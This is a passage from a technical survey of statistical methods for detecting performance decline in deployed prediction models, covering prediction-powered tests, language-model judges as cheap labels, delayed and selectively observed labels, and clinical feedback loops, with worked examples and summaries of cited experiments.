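- The labelled-only test bet on the same labelled cases and ignored the rest. It rejected the null hypothesis much later than the corrected test.
- The imputation test treated predicted errors as true. It rejected earliest, but before the error rate had actually passed the tolerated level. This was a false alarm with very strong apparent evidence.

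None of the tests rejected on an unchanged stream. The corrected test's wealth stayed near 1, while the labelled-only test's wealth fell lower, as expected given that the corrected test makes smaller bets.

In another experiment, the researchers used repeated confidence sequences to look for any change at all. This time the change began abruptly, 30% of the way through the stream, when they switched 21% of the labels. They then raised that share gradually to 36% by the end. The corrected detector found the change, but the labelled-only detector never raised an alarm.

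These results show that the method works on a real prediction task with very few labels, but they give little evidence of how much time it saves. Both experiments use one dataset and artificial changes, and the paper plots individual streams without reporting average delays or false-alarm rates over many runs. The first change was also extreme, since every label was wrong by the middle of the stream.

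A more serious problem is that the researchers created the change by switching labels at random, with a probability that depended only on time, so the inputs contained no evidence of it. All the evidence came from the labelled cases, which the labelled-only test also had. Retraining used this evidence to update the predicted errors on unlabelled cases but could not add to it. Knowing which cases the model usually gets wrong can still make an estimate more precise, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two tests. Much of the difference probably came from how they set their stakes.

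A stronger detector that used only the labelled cases might have done much better. If the error rate rises from 10% to 30% and the auditor knows the old rate, the first-order formula gives a delay of only about 60 labels, or 12,000 cases at this label budget.

Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction*, returned to the forest-cover data with a more informative kind of change. After the change-point, they selected difficult cases with increasing probability, so the inputs did change. They also used a different correction. For each case, their error predictor gives a set of plausible losses, which may contain "right", "wrong" or both, and the test uses the lowest loss in the set. It then subtracts the rate at which such sets miss the true loss. In the running example, the payoff before a final rescaling would be

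1 + λ · (lowest plausible loss − 0.10 − miss rate).

If the sets miss the truth 5% of the time, the wealth can grow only when the predictor confidently flags more than 15% of cases. This version does not divide by π, so a small label budget does not force the auditor to make tiny bets, and the auditor does not have to choose cases at random. But its guarantee depends on having the correct miss rate, which the auditor has to learn from labels and which may rise after a concept shift. The test again rejected much sooner than one using labels alone, but the evidence is again a single figure from the same dataset.

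### A test with language models as judges

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports a more systematic test, with repeated runs and measured delays. A cheap language model scores every response of an AI assistant on five qualities, such as helpfulness. A stronger and more expensive model scores a random sample, and Li treats its scores as the truth. The responses fall into six topics, so Li runs 30 prediction-powered tests, one for each combination of quality and topic. The labelling probability limits the stakes in the same way as above.

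The simulated decline was hard to detect because it affected only the helpfulness of creative writing, and because Li chose responses that the strong judge rated low and the cheap judge rated high. The cheap judge's scores therefore didn't reveal the decline. Each stream had 1,200 responses, and the decline began at response 300. The table shows the results of 60 runs, and the median delay includes only the runs that raised an alarm.

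| Share scored by strong judge | Runs without an alarm | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 789 responses |
| 20% | 50% | about 660 responses |
| 30% | 28% | about 585 responses |
| all | 2% | 327 responses |

None of these settings produced a false alarm in runs without a decline. As expected from the theory, the correction protected against false alarms from a misleading error predictor, but detection depended on the strong judge's labels. With 10% of responses labelled, the test almost always missed the decline.

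Detecting this decline required a separate test for each topic. When Li pooled all the topics into one test per quality, the unaffected topics diluted the change, and the pooled test never detected it with 10%, 20% or 30% of responses labelled. An owner who expects problems in only some groups of cases should therefore test each group separately, although each extra group raises the threshold needed to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same.

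Another risk of using a model as the source of true labels is that its labels may become stricter. The correction removes the difference between the guesses and the labels, so the estimated error rate would then rise even though the monitored system had not changed. Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of responses with human scores and regularly have the strong judge score them again. Because the responses and human scores stay the same, a growing gap between the human scores and the judge's means the judge has changed.

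With 200 such responses and one rescored for every five new ones, this check detected an actual change of judge model in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 responses. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the main test often raised an alarm too. A rule that waited up to 300 more responses for the human-scored set to confirm a change of judge identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 120 runs on a second dataset of text summaries.

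### Choosing which cases to label

So far every case has had the same chance of being labelled. The variance formula suggests that the auditor could reduce the variance by labelling more of the cases where the error predictor is likely to be wrong. Zrnic and Candès recommend making the labelling probability π proportional to the expected size of the predictor's mistake.

For example, suppose the error predictor is wrong on 2% of domestic payments and 24.5% of foreign ones, and one payment in five is foreign. Overall, it is wrong on 6.5% of payments, as in the earlier example. If the auditor can label 1% of all payments, the best plan is to label 0.67% of domestic payments and 2.3% of foreign ones. This reduces the variance by about 30%, as much as collecting 44% more labels would. The calculation assumes that the auditor knows how often the predictor is wrong on each type of payment.

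In practice the auditor has to estimate where the predictor is unreliable, and the gain can disappear. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran Zrnic and Candès's sequential method, which mixes uncertainty-based and constant labelling probabilities, on a post-election survey. A constant probability alone gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the equal mixture Zrnic and Candès had used. It also did about as well or better on wine ratings, politeness scores and a synthetic dataset.

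Sfyraki and Wang also tested a rule that quickly settled on a constant labelling probability but kept retraining the predictor. It matched the mixed method, and both did better than a constant probability with a fixed predictor. This suggests that most of the benefit came from training on the new labels, and little from choosing which cases to label. Their theory shows only that a constant probability is best among rules that ignore the current input, so it does not rule out a gain from a rule that uses the input well.

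Prediction-powered e-values limit the possible gain further. The condition π ≥ 1 − a/b must hold for every case, so the smallest labelling probability determines the largest allowed stake. If the auditor labelled only 0.67% of domestic payments, the stake for all payments would have to fall by a third, which would cancel much of the advantage of the extra foreign labels.

Csillag and colleagues avoid this by giving every case a minimum probability of being labelled and labelling more often where an approximate formula predicts that a label would make the wealth grow faster. In the forest-cover experiment, this version rejected the null hypothesis only slightly earlier than the version with a constant labelling probability. It also used slightly more labels, which may account for the difference.

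The formula can fail when the error predictor is biased. Li applied it to the language-model judges, where the cheap judge gave nearly every response a score above the required level. The predicted benefit of a label was therefore always zero, so the rule gave every case the minimum probability of being labelled. When that minimum was 10%, the rule missed the mild decline in at least 95% of runs. Another rule labelled cases when the cheap judge's score was close to the required level. It detected every mild decline, but cost almost 90% as much as having the strong judge score everything.

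Li's own rule does not use the inputs. It raises the labelling probability as the wealth approaches the alarm threshold. The guarantee still holds because the probability depends only on past evidence. A higher probability also permits larger stakes. With a minimum probability of 10%, the rule missed the mild decline in 53% of runs at 28% of the cost of full scoring. A constant probability of 20% missed it in 50% of runs at 33% of the cost.

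## How much delay the unlabelled cases save

Correcting predicted errors with true labels keeps false alarms under control. Zhang and colleagues measured how much sooner the alarm comes with this correction. They added it to Podkopaev and Ramdas's running-risk monitor, which raises an alarm when the average error rate since launch is clearly above a limit, and called the result prediction-powered risk monitoring. They then ran both versions on the same data.

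### The corrected estimate and its weight

The monitor works in steps. Each step brings a few labelled cases and more unlabelled ones, in the main experiments 1 and 15. For a single step, the estimated error rate is the sum of two parts:

- η × the average predicted error on the unlabelled cases
- the average true error on the labelled cases, minus η × their average predicted error.

The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the error predictor. At η = 0 the monitor uses labels alone, and at η = 1 it uses the ordinary prediction-powered estimate. The estimate is right on average for any fixed η.

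Suppose η is 0.75 and the error predictor flags 3 of the 15 unlabelled cases. The unlabelled cases then contribute 0.75 × 3/15 = 0.15 to the estimate for this step. If the labelled case is an error that the predictor missed, the estimate is 0.15 + 1 = 1.15. If it is a correct answer that the predictor flagged, the estimate is 0.15 − 0.75 = −0.60. Neither number is a possible error rate, but the monitor uses only the average over all steps since launch.

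The best weight is the one that gives the estimate the lowest variance. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases per step, it is

η = Cov(true error, predicted error) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(predicted error)].

If the predicted errors are unrelated to the true ones, their best weight is zero. Otherwise, the best weight reduces the variance by the fraction ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true errors, n is the number of labelled cases and N is the number of unlabelled cases. With 15 unlabelled cases per label, the variance falls by 60% at a correlation of 0.8, but only by 23% at 0.5.

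The auditor has to estimate the covariance and variance from data. Zhang and colleagues use the last 60 steps, excluding the current one, because a weight that depends on the current cases can bias the estimate. In the running example, the error predictor flags 9% of cases before the change. Suppose an auditor sets the weight η to 1 when the labelled case is not flagged and to 0 when it is. On 91% of steps, the unlabelled cases then add 9 percentage points on average, with nothing subtracted. This makes the estimate too high by 0.91 × 0.09, or about 8 points, so a healthy error rate of 10% looks like 18%. The auditor can avoid this bias by fixing the weight before the cases arrive.

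### Measured time to alarm

In the first experiment, the deployed model was a small network that classified images, and a much deeper network supplied the predicted labels. Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the images. In the second experiment, a small language model answered multiple-choice and similar questions from several public tests, and a larger language model served as judge. From step 200, the researchers introduced harder questions, chosen because another model had failed on them.

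| | Average error rate passes the limit | Alarm with correction | Alarm with labels alone | Delay saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | step 600 | about 760 | about 800 | 40 of 200 steps (20%) |
| Harder questions | step 280 | about 500 | about 530 | 30 of 250 steps (12%) |

A label-free monitor, the one by Schirmer and colleagues, raised no alarm on the noisy images during the experiment.

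The last column counts from the step at which the average passed the limit. If we count from step 200, when the harder questions arrived, the saving is 30 of 330 steps, or 9%. The running average took 80 of those 330 steps to reach the limit, and no error predictor can shorten that part.

The saving depends heavily on the judge. Zhang and colleagues repeated the question-answering test with five judges, from the weakest to the strongest, and compared a fixed weight of 1 with the weight learned from the last 60 steps. The last column compares the delay using the learned weight with the delay of about 250 steps using labels alone.

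| Judge | Alarm, fixed weight | Alarm, learned weight | Delay saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 | 8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 | 32% |

With the weakest judge and a fixed weight, the correction barely shortened the delay. When the weight was learned, the alarm came 19 steps earlier with this judge and 11 steps earlier with the strongest. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, so a current model might shorten the delay more.

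The deployed model can sometimes supply the predicted labels itself, without a separate judge. In another image test, the predicted label was the model's most likely answer, and the loss was the squared difference between the model's confidence scores and the label. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 using true labels alone. The correction also led to earlier alarms for a medical language model and for a radio receiver, where the task was to detect an outdated channel estimate.

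Zhang and colleagues also ran the question-answering monitor many times without any harmful change. The share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the 15% target throughout, as the theory predicts.

These tests were easier for the method than the running example would be. One case in 16 had a label, or about 6%, compared with 1% in the running example. The main experiments also allowed a 25% lifetime probability of a false alarm, far more than most owners would accept. The model had also performed well for at most a few hundred steps before each decline.

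### A wider range costs part of the gain

The gains in the tables look much smaller than a 60% fall in variance, and Zhang and colleagues' approximate formulas for the delay explain most of the difference. The formulas assume that the harm is present from launch, so no earlier period of good performance dilutes the average, and that the auditor knows the limit exactly.

Let p be the true error rate, θ the limit and Δ = p − θ the margin between them. Let v be the variance of the estimate from one step. After t steps, the lower confidence limit for the average error rate is about

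p − ln(1/δ)/(λt) − ψ(λ)·v/λ, with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

Here δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, plays the part of the gambler's stake. The alarm comes when this limit passes θ. Solving for t gives

t = ln(1/δ) / (λΔ − ψ(λ)·v).

The first term in the denominator is the evidence gained per step, and the second is what random variation takes away. The best stake is λ = Δ/(Δ + v), and with it the delay becomes

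t = ln(1/δ) / (Δ − v·ln(1 + Δ/v)).

If the error rate is 20%, the limit is 15%, one label arrives per step and δ = 0.2, then v is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the delay with labels alone is 1.609/0.00649 = 248 steps.

The confidence limit requires values between 0 and 1, but the corrected estimate for a single step can range from −η to 1 + η. The monitor therefore rescales the estimate to between 0 and 1, which divides the margin by 1 + 2η and the variance by (1 + 2η)². At a correlation of 0.8, the best weight η is 0.75 and the variance is 0.064. Rescaling reduces the margin to 0.02 and the variance to 0.0102, and the formula then gives 181 steps.

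The table repeats this calculation for other error predictors, using the weight that minimises the variance and the best stake for each. The calculations assume that each predictor flags 20% of cases, the same as the true error rate.

| Correlation of predicted and true errors | Variance of one step | Steps to alarm | Change in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| labels alone | 0.160 | 248 | |
| 0.3 | 0.147 | 253 | 2% longer |
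| 0.5 | 0.123 | 237 | 4% shorter |
| 0.8 | 0.064 | 181 | 27% shorter |
| 1 (perfect) | 0.010 | 114 | 54% shorter |
| all 16 cases labelled | 0.010 | 50 | 80% shorter |

When the error predictor's correlation is below about 0.39, the correction delays the alarm. A perfect error predictor gives the estimate the same variance as labelling all 16 cases, but the alarm takes more than twice as long as it would with all 16 labels, because the monitor has to allow for the predictor being wrong. The stakes in prediction-powered e-values are small for the same reason. An error predictor with a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance as much as 1.5 extra labels per step would, but it shortens the delay only as much as about half an extra label would.

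Zhang and colleagues state the condition for a gain with the same stake λ for both methods. The corrected monitor is faster exactly when

2η(1 + 2η)·λΔ < ψ(λ)·[(1 + 2η)²·v(labels) − v(corrected)].

The left side is the loss from the smaller margin, and the right side is the gain from the lower noise. Using the same stake for labels alone and for the corrected method puts the corrected method at a disadvantage. The best stake for labels alone is 0.24, and with that stake the corrected method would have a delay of 365 steps even at a correlation of 0.8. With a stake of 0.66, its delay is 181 steps. In practice the monitor averages over many stakes, so the owner doesn't have to choose one.

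The delay is shortest when the weight η is smaller than the one that minimizes variance, because a smaller η keeps the range narrower. At a correlation of 0.5, lowering η from 0.47 to 0.28 shortens the delay from 237 to 230 steps. With η chosen to minimize delay, the correction would help at any correlation above about 0.2.

In a simulation with an error rate of 50% and a limit of 42%, Zhang and colleagues found that the formulas came close to the actual delays. A stricter limit on false alarms lengthens both delays by the same factor. At δ = 0.05 the delays are 462 and 336 steps, so the saving is still 27%.

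A long good record reduces the saving. Suppose the error rate in the running example doubles after 100 good days and the limit is 15%. With a correlation of 0.8 throughout and the best stake for each method, the same approximation, extended to this case, gives a delay of about 171 days with labels alone and 146 with the correction, a saving of about 14%. An owner who wants a fast alarm would gain far more by replacing the running average with restarted bets than by adding an error predictor to it.

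### Learning the weight from few labels

The calculations above assume that the auditor knows the best weight. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated how much accuracy is lost by estimating it in PPI++, the standard version of prediction-powered inference with an adjustable weight. The earlier theoretical guarantee that PPI++ is never worse than an estimate from labels alone holds only when the number of labels is very large.

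For normally distributed data and unlimited unlabelled cases, Mani and colleagues prove that PPI++ beats using the labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.35 with 10 labels and 0.13 with 60. If the predictions are uninformative, the estimated weight still differs from zero by chance, which raises the variance by a factor of 1 + 1/(n − 1), an increase of 11% with 10 labels and less than 2% with 60.

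Using the same labels for the weight and the estimate causes a second problem, because the usual formula then always gives a smaller variance than for labels alone, even when the true variance is larger. On data from AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structure, the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. With 20 labels, the resulting intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from labels alone.

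Splitting the labels into two halves, and using each half to set the weight for the other, removes the bias but raises the required correlation to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.58 with 10 labels. On the AlphaFold data, where the correlation was 0.81, the rule for bell-shaped data implies that eight labels should be enough, but the split version became better than labels alone only at about 20.

A monitor that estimates its weight from past steps avoids the bias without splitting the data. With a window of 60 labels, noise in the weight has little effect according to these formulas. The wider range of the corrected estimate is the stricter constraint in the example above, since it requires a correlation of 0.39 instead of 0.13.

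In *Anytime-valid, Bayes-assisted, Prediction-Powered Inference*, Kilian, Cortinovis and Caron construct confidence sequences that don't require the losses to have known bounds, so they don't have to allow for the losses' full range. But the sequences' guarantee holds only in the limit of many labels. In most of their tests, Kilian and colleagues counted the sequences' mistakes only from the 40th label, a starting point they describe as arbitrary. The auditor in the running example would have to wait four days for 40 labels before relying on such a sequence. If the auditor started a new sequence at every label to look for a change, each one would need the same wait.

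### Accuracy and correlation of a judge

Owners usually describe a judge model by its accuracy, but the delay depends on the correlation between predicted and true errors. The two can be far apart when errors are rare. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones:

| True error rate | Correlation | Largest possible fall in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 64% |
| 20% | 0.73 | 53% |
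| 10% | 0.62 | 39% |
| 2% | 0.35 | 12% |

At an error rate of 2%, most of the cases this judge flags are false alarms, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a related correction, which uses the judge's measured error rates, has the greatest advantage over human labels alone when about half of the answers are right. It also finds that more accurate judges help over a wider range. A deployed model that is nearly always right is therefore a difficult case even for a good judge.

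Judges are often prompted with a few example answers marked as acceptable or not, and these examples can also distort their verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), an unbalanced set of examples pushed the measured accuracy up but never down. Balancing the examples removed this inflation, although the judge remained unreliable on individual answers. This evidence comes from a single pair of models. A judge that is too generous overall does little harm to a corrected monitor, which uses the true labels to correct for the judge's average error. But unreliable verdicts on individual answers lower the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels, which delays the alarm.

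Some owners measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such a calibration may not hold equally well for different models, which makes comparisons between models fragile. The same problem can arise when an owner updates the deployed model, because the judge may be better at spotting the old version's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using new labels at every step. For steps without a label, they offer a variant that uses the label-free lower limit and therefore relies on that method's untestable assumption.

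### Betting on the predictions themselves

When the correlation is low, the best weight is close to zero and the unlabelled cases hardly count. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, propose a test that still uses them. For a deployed model, it would work like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled and unlabelled cases, train a small error predictor on the labelled ones, and use it to predict errors on the rest.
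2. Compute a score that rises with the number of predicted errors.
3. Draw many artificial batches that look like data from the normal period, and put each through the same procedure.
4. Divide the score of the real batch by the average score of all the batches, including the real one.

With a real score of 30 and three artificial scores of 20, 25 and 25, the average of all four is 25, and the result is 30/25 = 1.2. If nothing has changed, the real batch is like the artificial ones, so the result is 1 on average. It is therefore an e-value, and the auditor can multiply the e-values from successive batches as in any other bet.

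Tenzer and colleagues simulated a rate that was 52% instead of 50%, with 15 labels per batch. When the correlation between the cheap signal and the truth was 0.3, prediction-powered inference did hardly better than labels alone, but the new test detected the difference clearly more often. With a correlation of 0.7 and 135 unlabelled cases per batch, a simple test on the cheap signal alone was the most powerful. In a test with language models, a judge helped detect the difference between a model that solved 59.4% of mathematics problems and one that solved 58%. Adding the new test to the existing ones again increased the share of runs that detected the difference, but every method often missed it when there were only ten unlabelled answers per batch.

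The version with a judge gets its extra power by assuming that the judge is equally accurate before and after the change. The corrected estimate doesn't need this assumption. In the earlier case where foreign payments become more common but also easier to judge, the test could raise a false alarm, while the corrected estimate would stay at 10% on average.

A second version assumes that the inputs stay the same and only the right answers change. It also beat the competing tests in simulations, but under this assumption the unlabelled cases contain no information about the change, so the improvement must come from better use of the labels. A detector that uses only labelled cases could do at least as well if its bets were well chosen.

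The artificial batches can also push the probability of a false alarm above its limit if they only approximate the normal period. Tenzer and colleagues bound the excess by the distance between the true and approximate distributions of all the data so far, which can only grow as monitoring continues. When there was no difference to detect, false alarms in their checks stayed below the 5% limit, but those checks lasted hundreds of batches, and a deployed model may need monitoring for years. They also measured how often the test succeeded by a given step, but left its expected delay as an open question.

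### When the change also makes the error predictor worse

An error predictor learns from old cases, so a change that harms the deployed model may also harm the predictor. Suppose first that the error rate rises to 20% because the inputs change, but the running example's error predictor still catches three quarters of the errors and wrongly flags 1.5% of cases. Its correlation with the true errors is then 0.79. With 15 unlabelled cases per label and the same 15% limit as before, the alarm takes about 188 steps, compared with 248 for labels alone.

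Now suppose that only the right answers change and all the new errors are among cases the predictor doesn't flag. The predictor still flags 9% of cases, and the correlation falls to 0.50. The corrected estimate and the limit on false alarms remain valid, but the alarm takes about 252 steps, slightly longer than with labels alone. This is also longer than the 237 steps in the earlier table, because a predictor that flags few cases needs a larger weight, which widens the range.

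These figures are for a weight that has already adapted. At first, the window of 60 past steps contains mostly old data, so the monitor gives the predictor too much weight. Zhang and colleagues found that shorter windows work better for sudden changes and longer ones for gradual changes.

Learning the weight limits the damage from a bad error predictor but may not remove it. In Zhang and colleagues' image tests, when the predictor was inaccurate from the start, the monitor with a learned weight was about as fast as labels alone, while one with a fixed weight could be slower. But the monitor must scale its estimates for the largest weight it permits, even when the current weight is zero. If that maximum is 1, the formula gives a delay of 328 steps for a useless predictor, 32% more than for labels alone. An owner who doubts the error predictor should therefore set a lower maximum.

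A language model can sometimes predict errors well even on questions it can't answer. In the question-answering test, the judge gave its own answer, and a disagreement with the deployed model counted as a predicted error. If both models are wrong but give different answers, the judge still correctly predicts an error, so it misses an error only when both give the same wrong answer. Models with similar training may share many mistakes, so a judge from a different family could be more useful than you'd expect from its own test score.

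Prior confidence in an error predictor carries the same risk. Kilian and colleagues let the auditor state in advance that the predictions are probably close to unbiased, which narrows the interval if the data agree and widens it if they don't. In the running example, with 200 labels, 90% confidence and a fairly confident prior, the interval for the predictor's bias would be about 17% narrower than without the prior while the model does well. If only the right answers changed, the bias would be 11 points and the interval about 18% wider than without the prior. The prior would therefore delay the alarm for the kind of change that only labels can reveal. *Asymptotically Log-Optimal Bayes-Assisted Confidence Sequences for Bounded Mean* makes the guarantee exact for losses with known bounds, even if the prior is wrong, but a wrong prior can still delay detection.

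## Labels that arrive late or only for some cases

In the running example, the auditor learns the correct answers on the day of the prediction. In practice, labels often take much longer. A disputed card payment can take one to six months to settle, and software teams commonly wait about 90 days for bug reports before counting a code change as free of defects. Other labels never arrive. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* that researchers have hardly explored data streams whose labels are both late and incomplete.

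### The same delay for every case

If every label arrives 30 days late, the CUSUM that detected the doubled error rate in 11 days takes 41, because the auditor sees the same series of right and wrong predictions 30 days later. Labelling more predictions each day shortens only the 11 days. With 20 labels a day, detection takes about 36 days, and even with every prediction labelled it takes more than 30.

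Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured the effect of late labels on a monitor that compares recent cases with older ones. The monitor computes one statistic for changes in the inputs (covariate shifts) and another for changes in the right answer for a given input (concept shifts). Only the second needs labels. With immediate labels, the monitor detected concept shifts after 1,300 cases. When the labels came 1,000 or 2,000 cases late, detection took 2,300 or 3,300 cases. Covariate shifts took no longer to detect, and there were still no false alarms. Oda gives these figures in one sentence, without their spread over repeated runs, but detection of concept shifts was delayed by exactly as many cases as the labels were, as expected.

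Gomes and colleagues found the same pattern with models that adapt themselves. Their artificial stream had 100,000 cases and three sudden changes. An ensemble of ten models used ADWIN to detect each change and then replaced outdated members. When the labels came 10,000 cases late, the detections also came about 10,000 cases late. In the meantime, the models kept learning from cases that predated the change, and their accuracy stayed below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, for longer.

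Delays usually vary from case to case. Suppose half of the labels take 10 days and half take 50, regardless of the answer. If the auditor feeds them into the CUSUM in order of arrival, half of the labels that arrive between day 10 and day 50 after the change describe cases from before it. The error rate across all labels arriving in that period is therefore 15%, and the score rises by an average of only 0.004 per label instead of 0.044. The auditor would do better to use only the quick labels, which give five cases a day at the new error rate of 20%, so the alarm comes about a month after the change. The quick labels are a fair sample only because the delay doesn't depend on the answer.

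### Delays that depend on the outcome

The delay often depends on the true label. A bug report can expose a defective code change within days, while a clean change counts as clean only after the 90 days have passed. Any label available for a change before then is therefore "defective". In other settings, wrong predictions take longer to identify than correct ones.

The table shows how much this can distort the apparent error rate. The model makes 1,000 predictions a day and gets 100 wrong, so the true error rate is always 10%. Each cell shows how many errors and correct predictions have labels by then, and the error rate among those labels.

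| Age of the cases | Errors come to light sooner | Errors come to light later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 errors, 180 correct: 25% | 20 errors, 540 correct: 3.6% |
| 60 days | 90 errors, 450 correct: 17% | 50 errors, 810 correct: 5.8% |
| 90 days | 100 errors, 900 correct: 10% | 100 errors, 900 correct: 10% |

In the right-hand column, a doubled error rate would show up after 30 days as 7.7%, less than the normal 10%. The auditor could notice the rise by comparing this figure with the usual one for cases of the same age, 3.6%. But if the bank merely started to process complaints faster, so that 40 of the 100 errors came to light within 30 days, the figure would rise to 6.9% with no change in the model, and the auditor would find it hard to tell the two events apart.

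It helps to divide the known errors by all sampled cases, not only those with labels. If errors come to light sooner, as in the middle column, 6% of all cases are known errors after 30 days, and 12% after the error rate doubles. A CUSUM set to detect this rise needs about 170 cases, or 17 days. With the 30-day wait, it raises the alarm about 47 days after the change, compared with about 101 days for an auditor who waits 90 days for every label. The faster method assumes that errors keep coming to light at the usual speed. To avoid assuming this, the auditor can count every case without a label as correct and test against the full 10% error rate. This can't overstate the error rate, but at 30 days the 12% of cases known to be errors is only two percentage points above that baseline.

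Another option is to monitor each true class separately, using recall (the share of actual frauds that the model catches) and specificity (the share of legitimate payments that it lets through). If the delay depends only on whether a payment was fraudulent, both measures are late but not otherwise distorted, because each uses only cases whose delays follow the same distribution.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) reports a simulated run that seems to contradict this. Fraud labels arrived after 60 steps and labels for legitimate payments after 5. Recall was 0.859 among the labelled cases, while the true recall was 0.711. Prati and de Faria attribute the gap to an excess of legitimate payments among the labelled cases, but that can't explain it, because recall is calculated from fraud cases alone. The gap was probably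 due to chance, since the average bias over 200 runs of a similar stream was −0.003.

Estimated recall is biased if the label delay depends on whether the model caught the fraud. Suppose the model catches 70 of one day's 100 frauds, and investigators confirm those 70 the next day. Customers report 10 of the 30 missed frauds within a month. Recall estimated at the end of that month is 70/80, or 87.5%, but the true recall is 70%.

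Monitoring each class separately also leaves fewer cases for each test. Prati and de Faria tested per-class detectors with immediate labels. When only the share of each class changed, these detectors raised no extra false alarms, whereas DDM, which tracks the overall error rate, raised many more with some classifiers. But the per-class detectors caught a sudden 20-point drop in recall only 19% of the time with about 25 positive cases after the change, compared with 85% with about 250. Where fraud is rare, collecting 250 positive cases can take longer than the label delay.

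### Answers hidden by the model's own decisions

A lender's model approves 800 of 1,000 loan applicants and refuses 200. Of the approved applicants, 40 default, and 60 of the refused ones would have repaid. The model is wrong about 100 people, or 10%, but the lender sees only the 40 defaults, an error rate of 5% among approved applicants. If the number of refused applicants who would have repaid later rises to 160, the true error rate doubles to 20%. The lender would not detect this change by monitoring only approved applicants, because their error rate is still 5%.

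The lender can solve this by granting loans to a random 10% of the applicants the model rejects. Each of these 20 people then counts ten times. This is reweighting by the probability of being observed:

error rate ≈ (1/n) · sum of (observed error / probability of observing that case).

Before the change, about 6 of the 20 repay, so the estimate is (40 + 6/0.1)/1,000 = 10%. After the change, about 16 repay, so the estimate is 20%.

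The weights also make the estimate noisier. If each applicant who would otherwise be rejected has a 10% chance of a loan, the random choice of whom to accept gives the estimate for 1,000 applicants a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. With a 1% chance, the standard error is 7.7 points, nearly as large as the rise the lender wants to detect. If the lender never lends to these applicants, weighting cannot make up for their missing labels.

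Prati and de Faria simulated a similar credit stream, in which the labels for flagged applicants stayed hidden except for a random 10%. Recall, here the share of actual defaulters that the model flags, was 43 points too low when computed from the visible labels alone, because these included every default the model missed but only a tenth of those it caught. Reweighting with the correct probabilities reduced the average bias to 3 points, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. On real card payments with labels hidden by simulation, reweighting was almost unbiased when the estimate used the whole stream. When the estimate gave more weight to recent cases, so that it was based on the equivalent of only 1.7 frauds, recall was on average 29 points too low.

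Reweighting also fails if the auditor is wrong about how likely each case was to be checked. In another version of the credit simulation, flagged applicants who would default had a 30% chance of being checked, while those who would repay had a 5% chance. Weights that ignored this difference made the recall estimate 23 percentage points too high. Such a difference can arise when investigators choose the cases that look most suspicious, for reasons that nobody records.

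### Patients whose treatment changes the outcome

In medicine, a prediction can change the outcome because clinicians act on it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 40 of them would do so without extra treatment. If clinicians treat 50 of the patients and halve their risk, 30 patients develop sepsis. If clinicians trust the model more and treat 80, the number falls to 24. The model seems to get worse, although its predictions of what would happen without treatment are as good as before.

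Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared ways to monitor a model when clinicians' responses to its predictions can change the outcomes. In their 12 simulated settings, the model predicted unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days, and clinicians could respond by scheduling a follow-up appointment. The predictions became less accurate from patient 500 on. A monitor that ignored the effect of follow-ups detected this change fastest when all patients were affected, partly because the follow-ups had already made the model look worse before the change. In other settings, it was among the slowest.

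Of the monitors that took treatment into account, the most powerful checked for overconfident predictions in any group of patients. It requires no weights, but it can raise an alarm for a small group that was badly calibrated from the start. Assigning follow-ups partly at random sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one, because there were then fewer such patients.

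A simpler approach is to monitor only untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, prove that this can work if the monitor tracks how often the event occurs at each level of predicted risk, instead of the overall error rate. One of two conditions must hold:

- Among patients with the same predicted risk, the clinicians' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. In the sepsis example, the 20 untreated patients would then still show a rate of 40%.
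- Clinicians choose the sicker patients, but the resulting gap stays constant. The untreated patients might always show 30% instead of 40%, and a later change in the true rate would still appear at its full size.

The mix of untreated patients changes as clinicians' trust in the model changes, so a fixed alarm threshold can be wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore designed a CUSUM with dynamic limits. It works as follows:

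1. Estimate the relation between predicted risk and outcome from an initial group of patients, assuming that the model worked normally for them.
2. For each new untreated patient, compare the outcome with the rate expected from earlier patients. Add up these differences from every possible change-point, and use the largest total.
3. Simulate many series of outcomes for the same patients as if nothing had changed. Set the limit so that the share of simulated series that have crossed it follows a schedule, which reaches, say, 10% at the end of monitoring.

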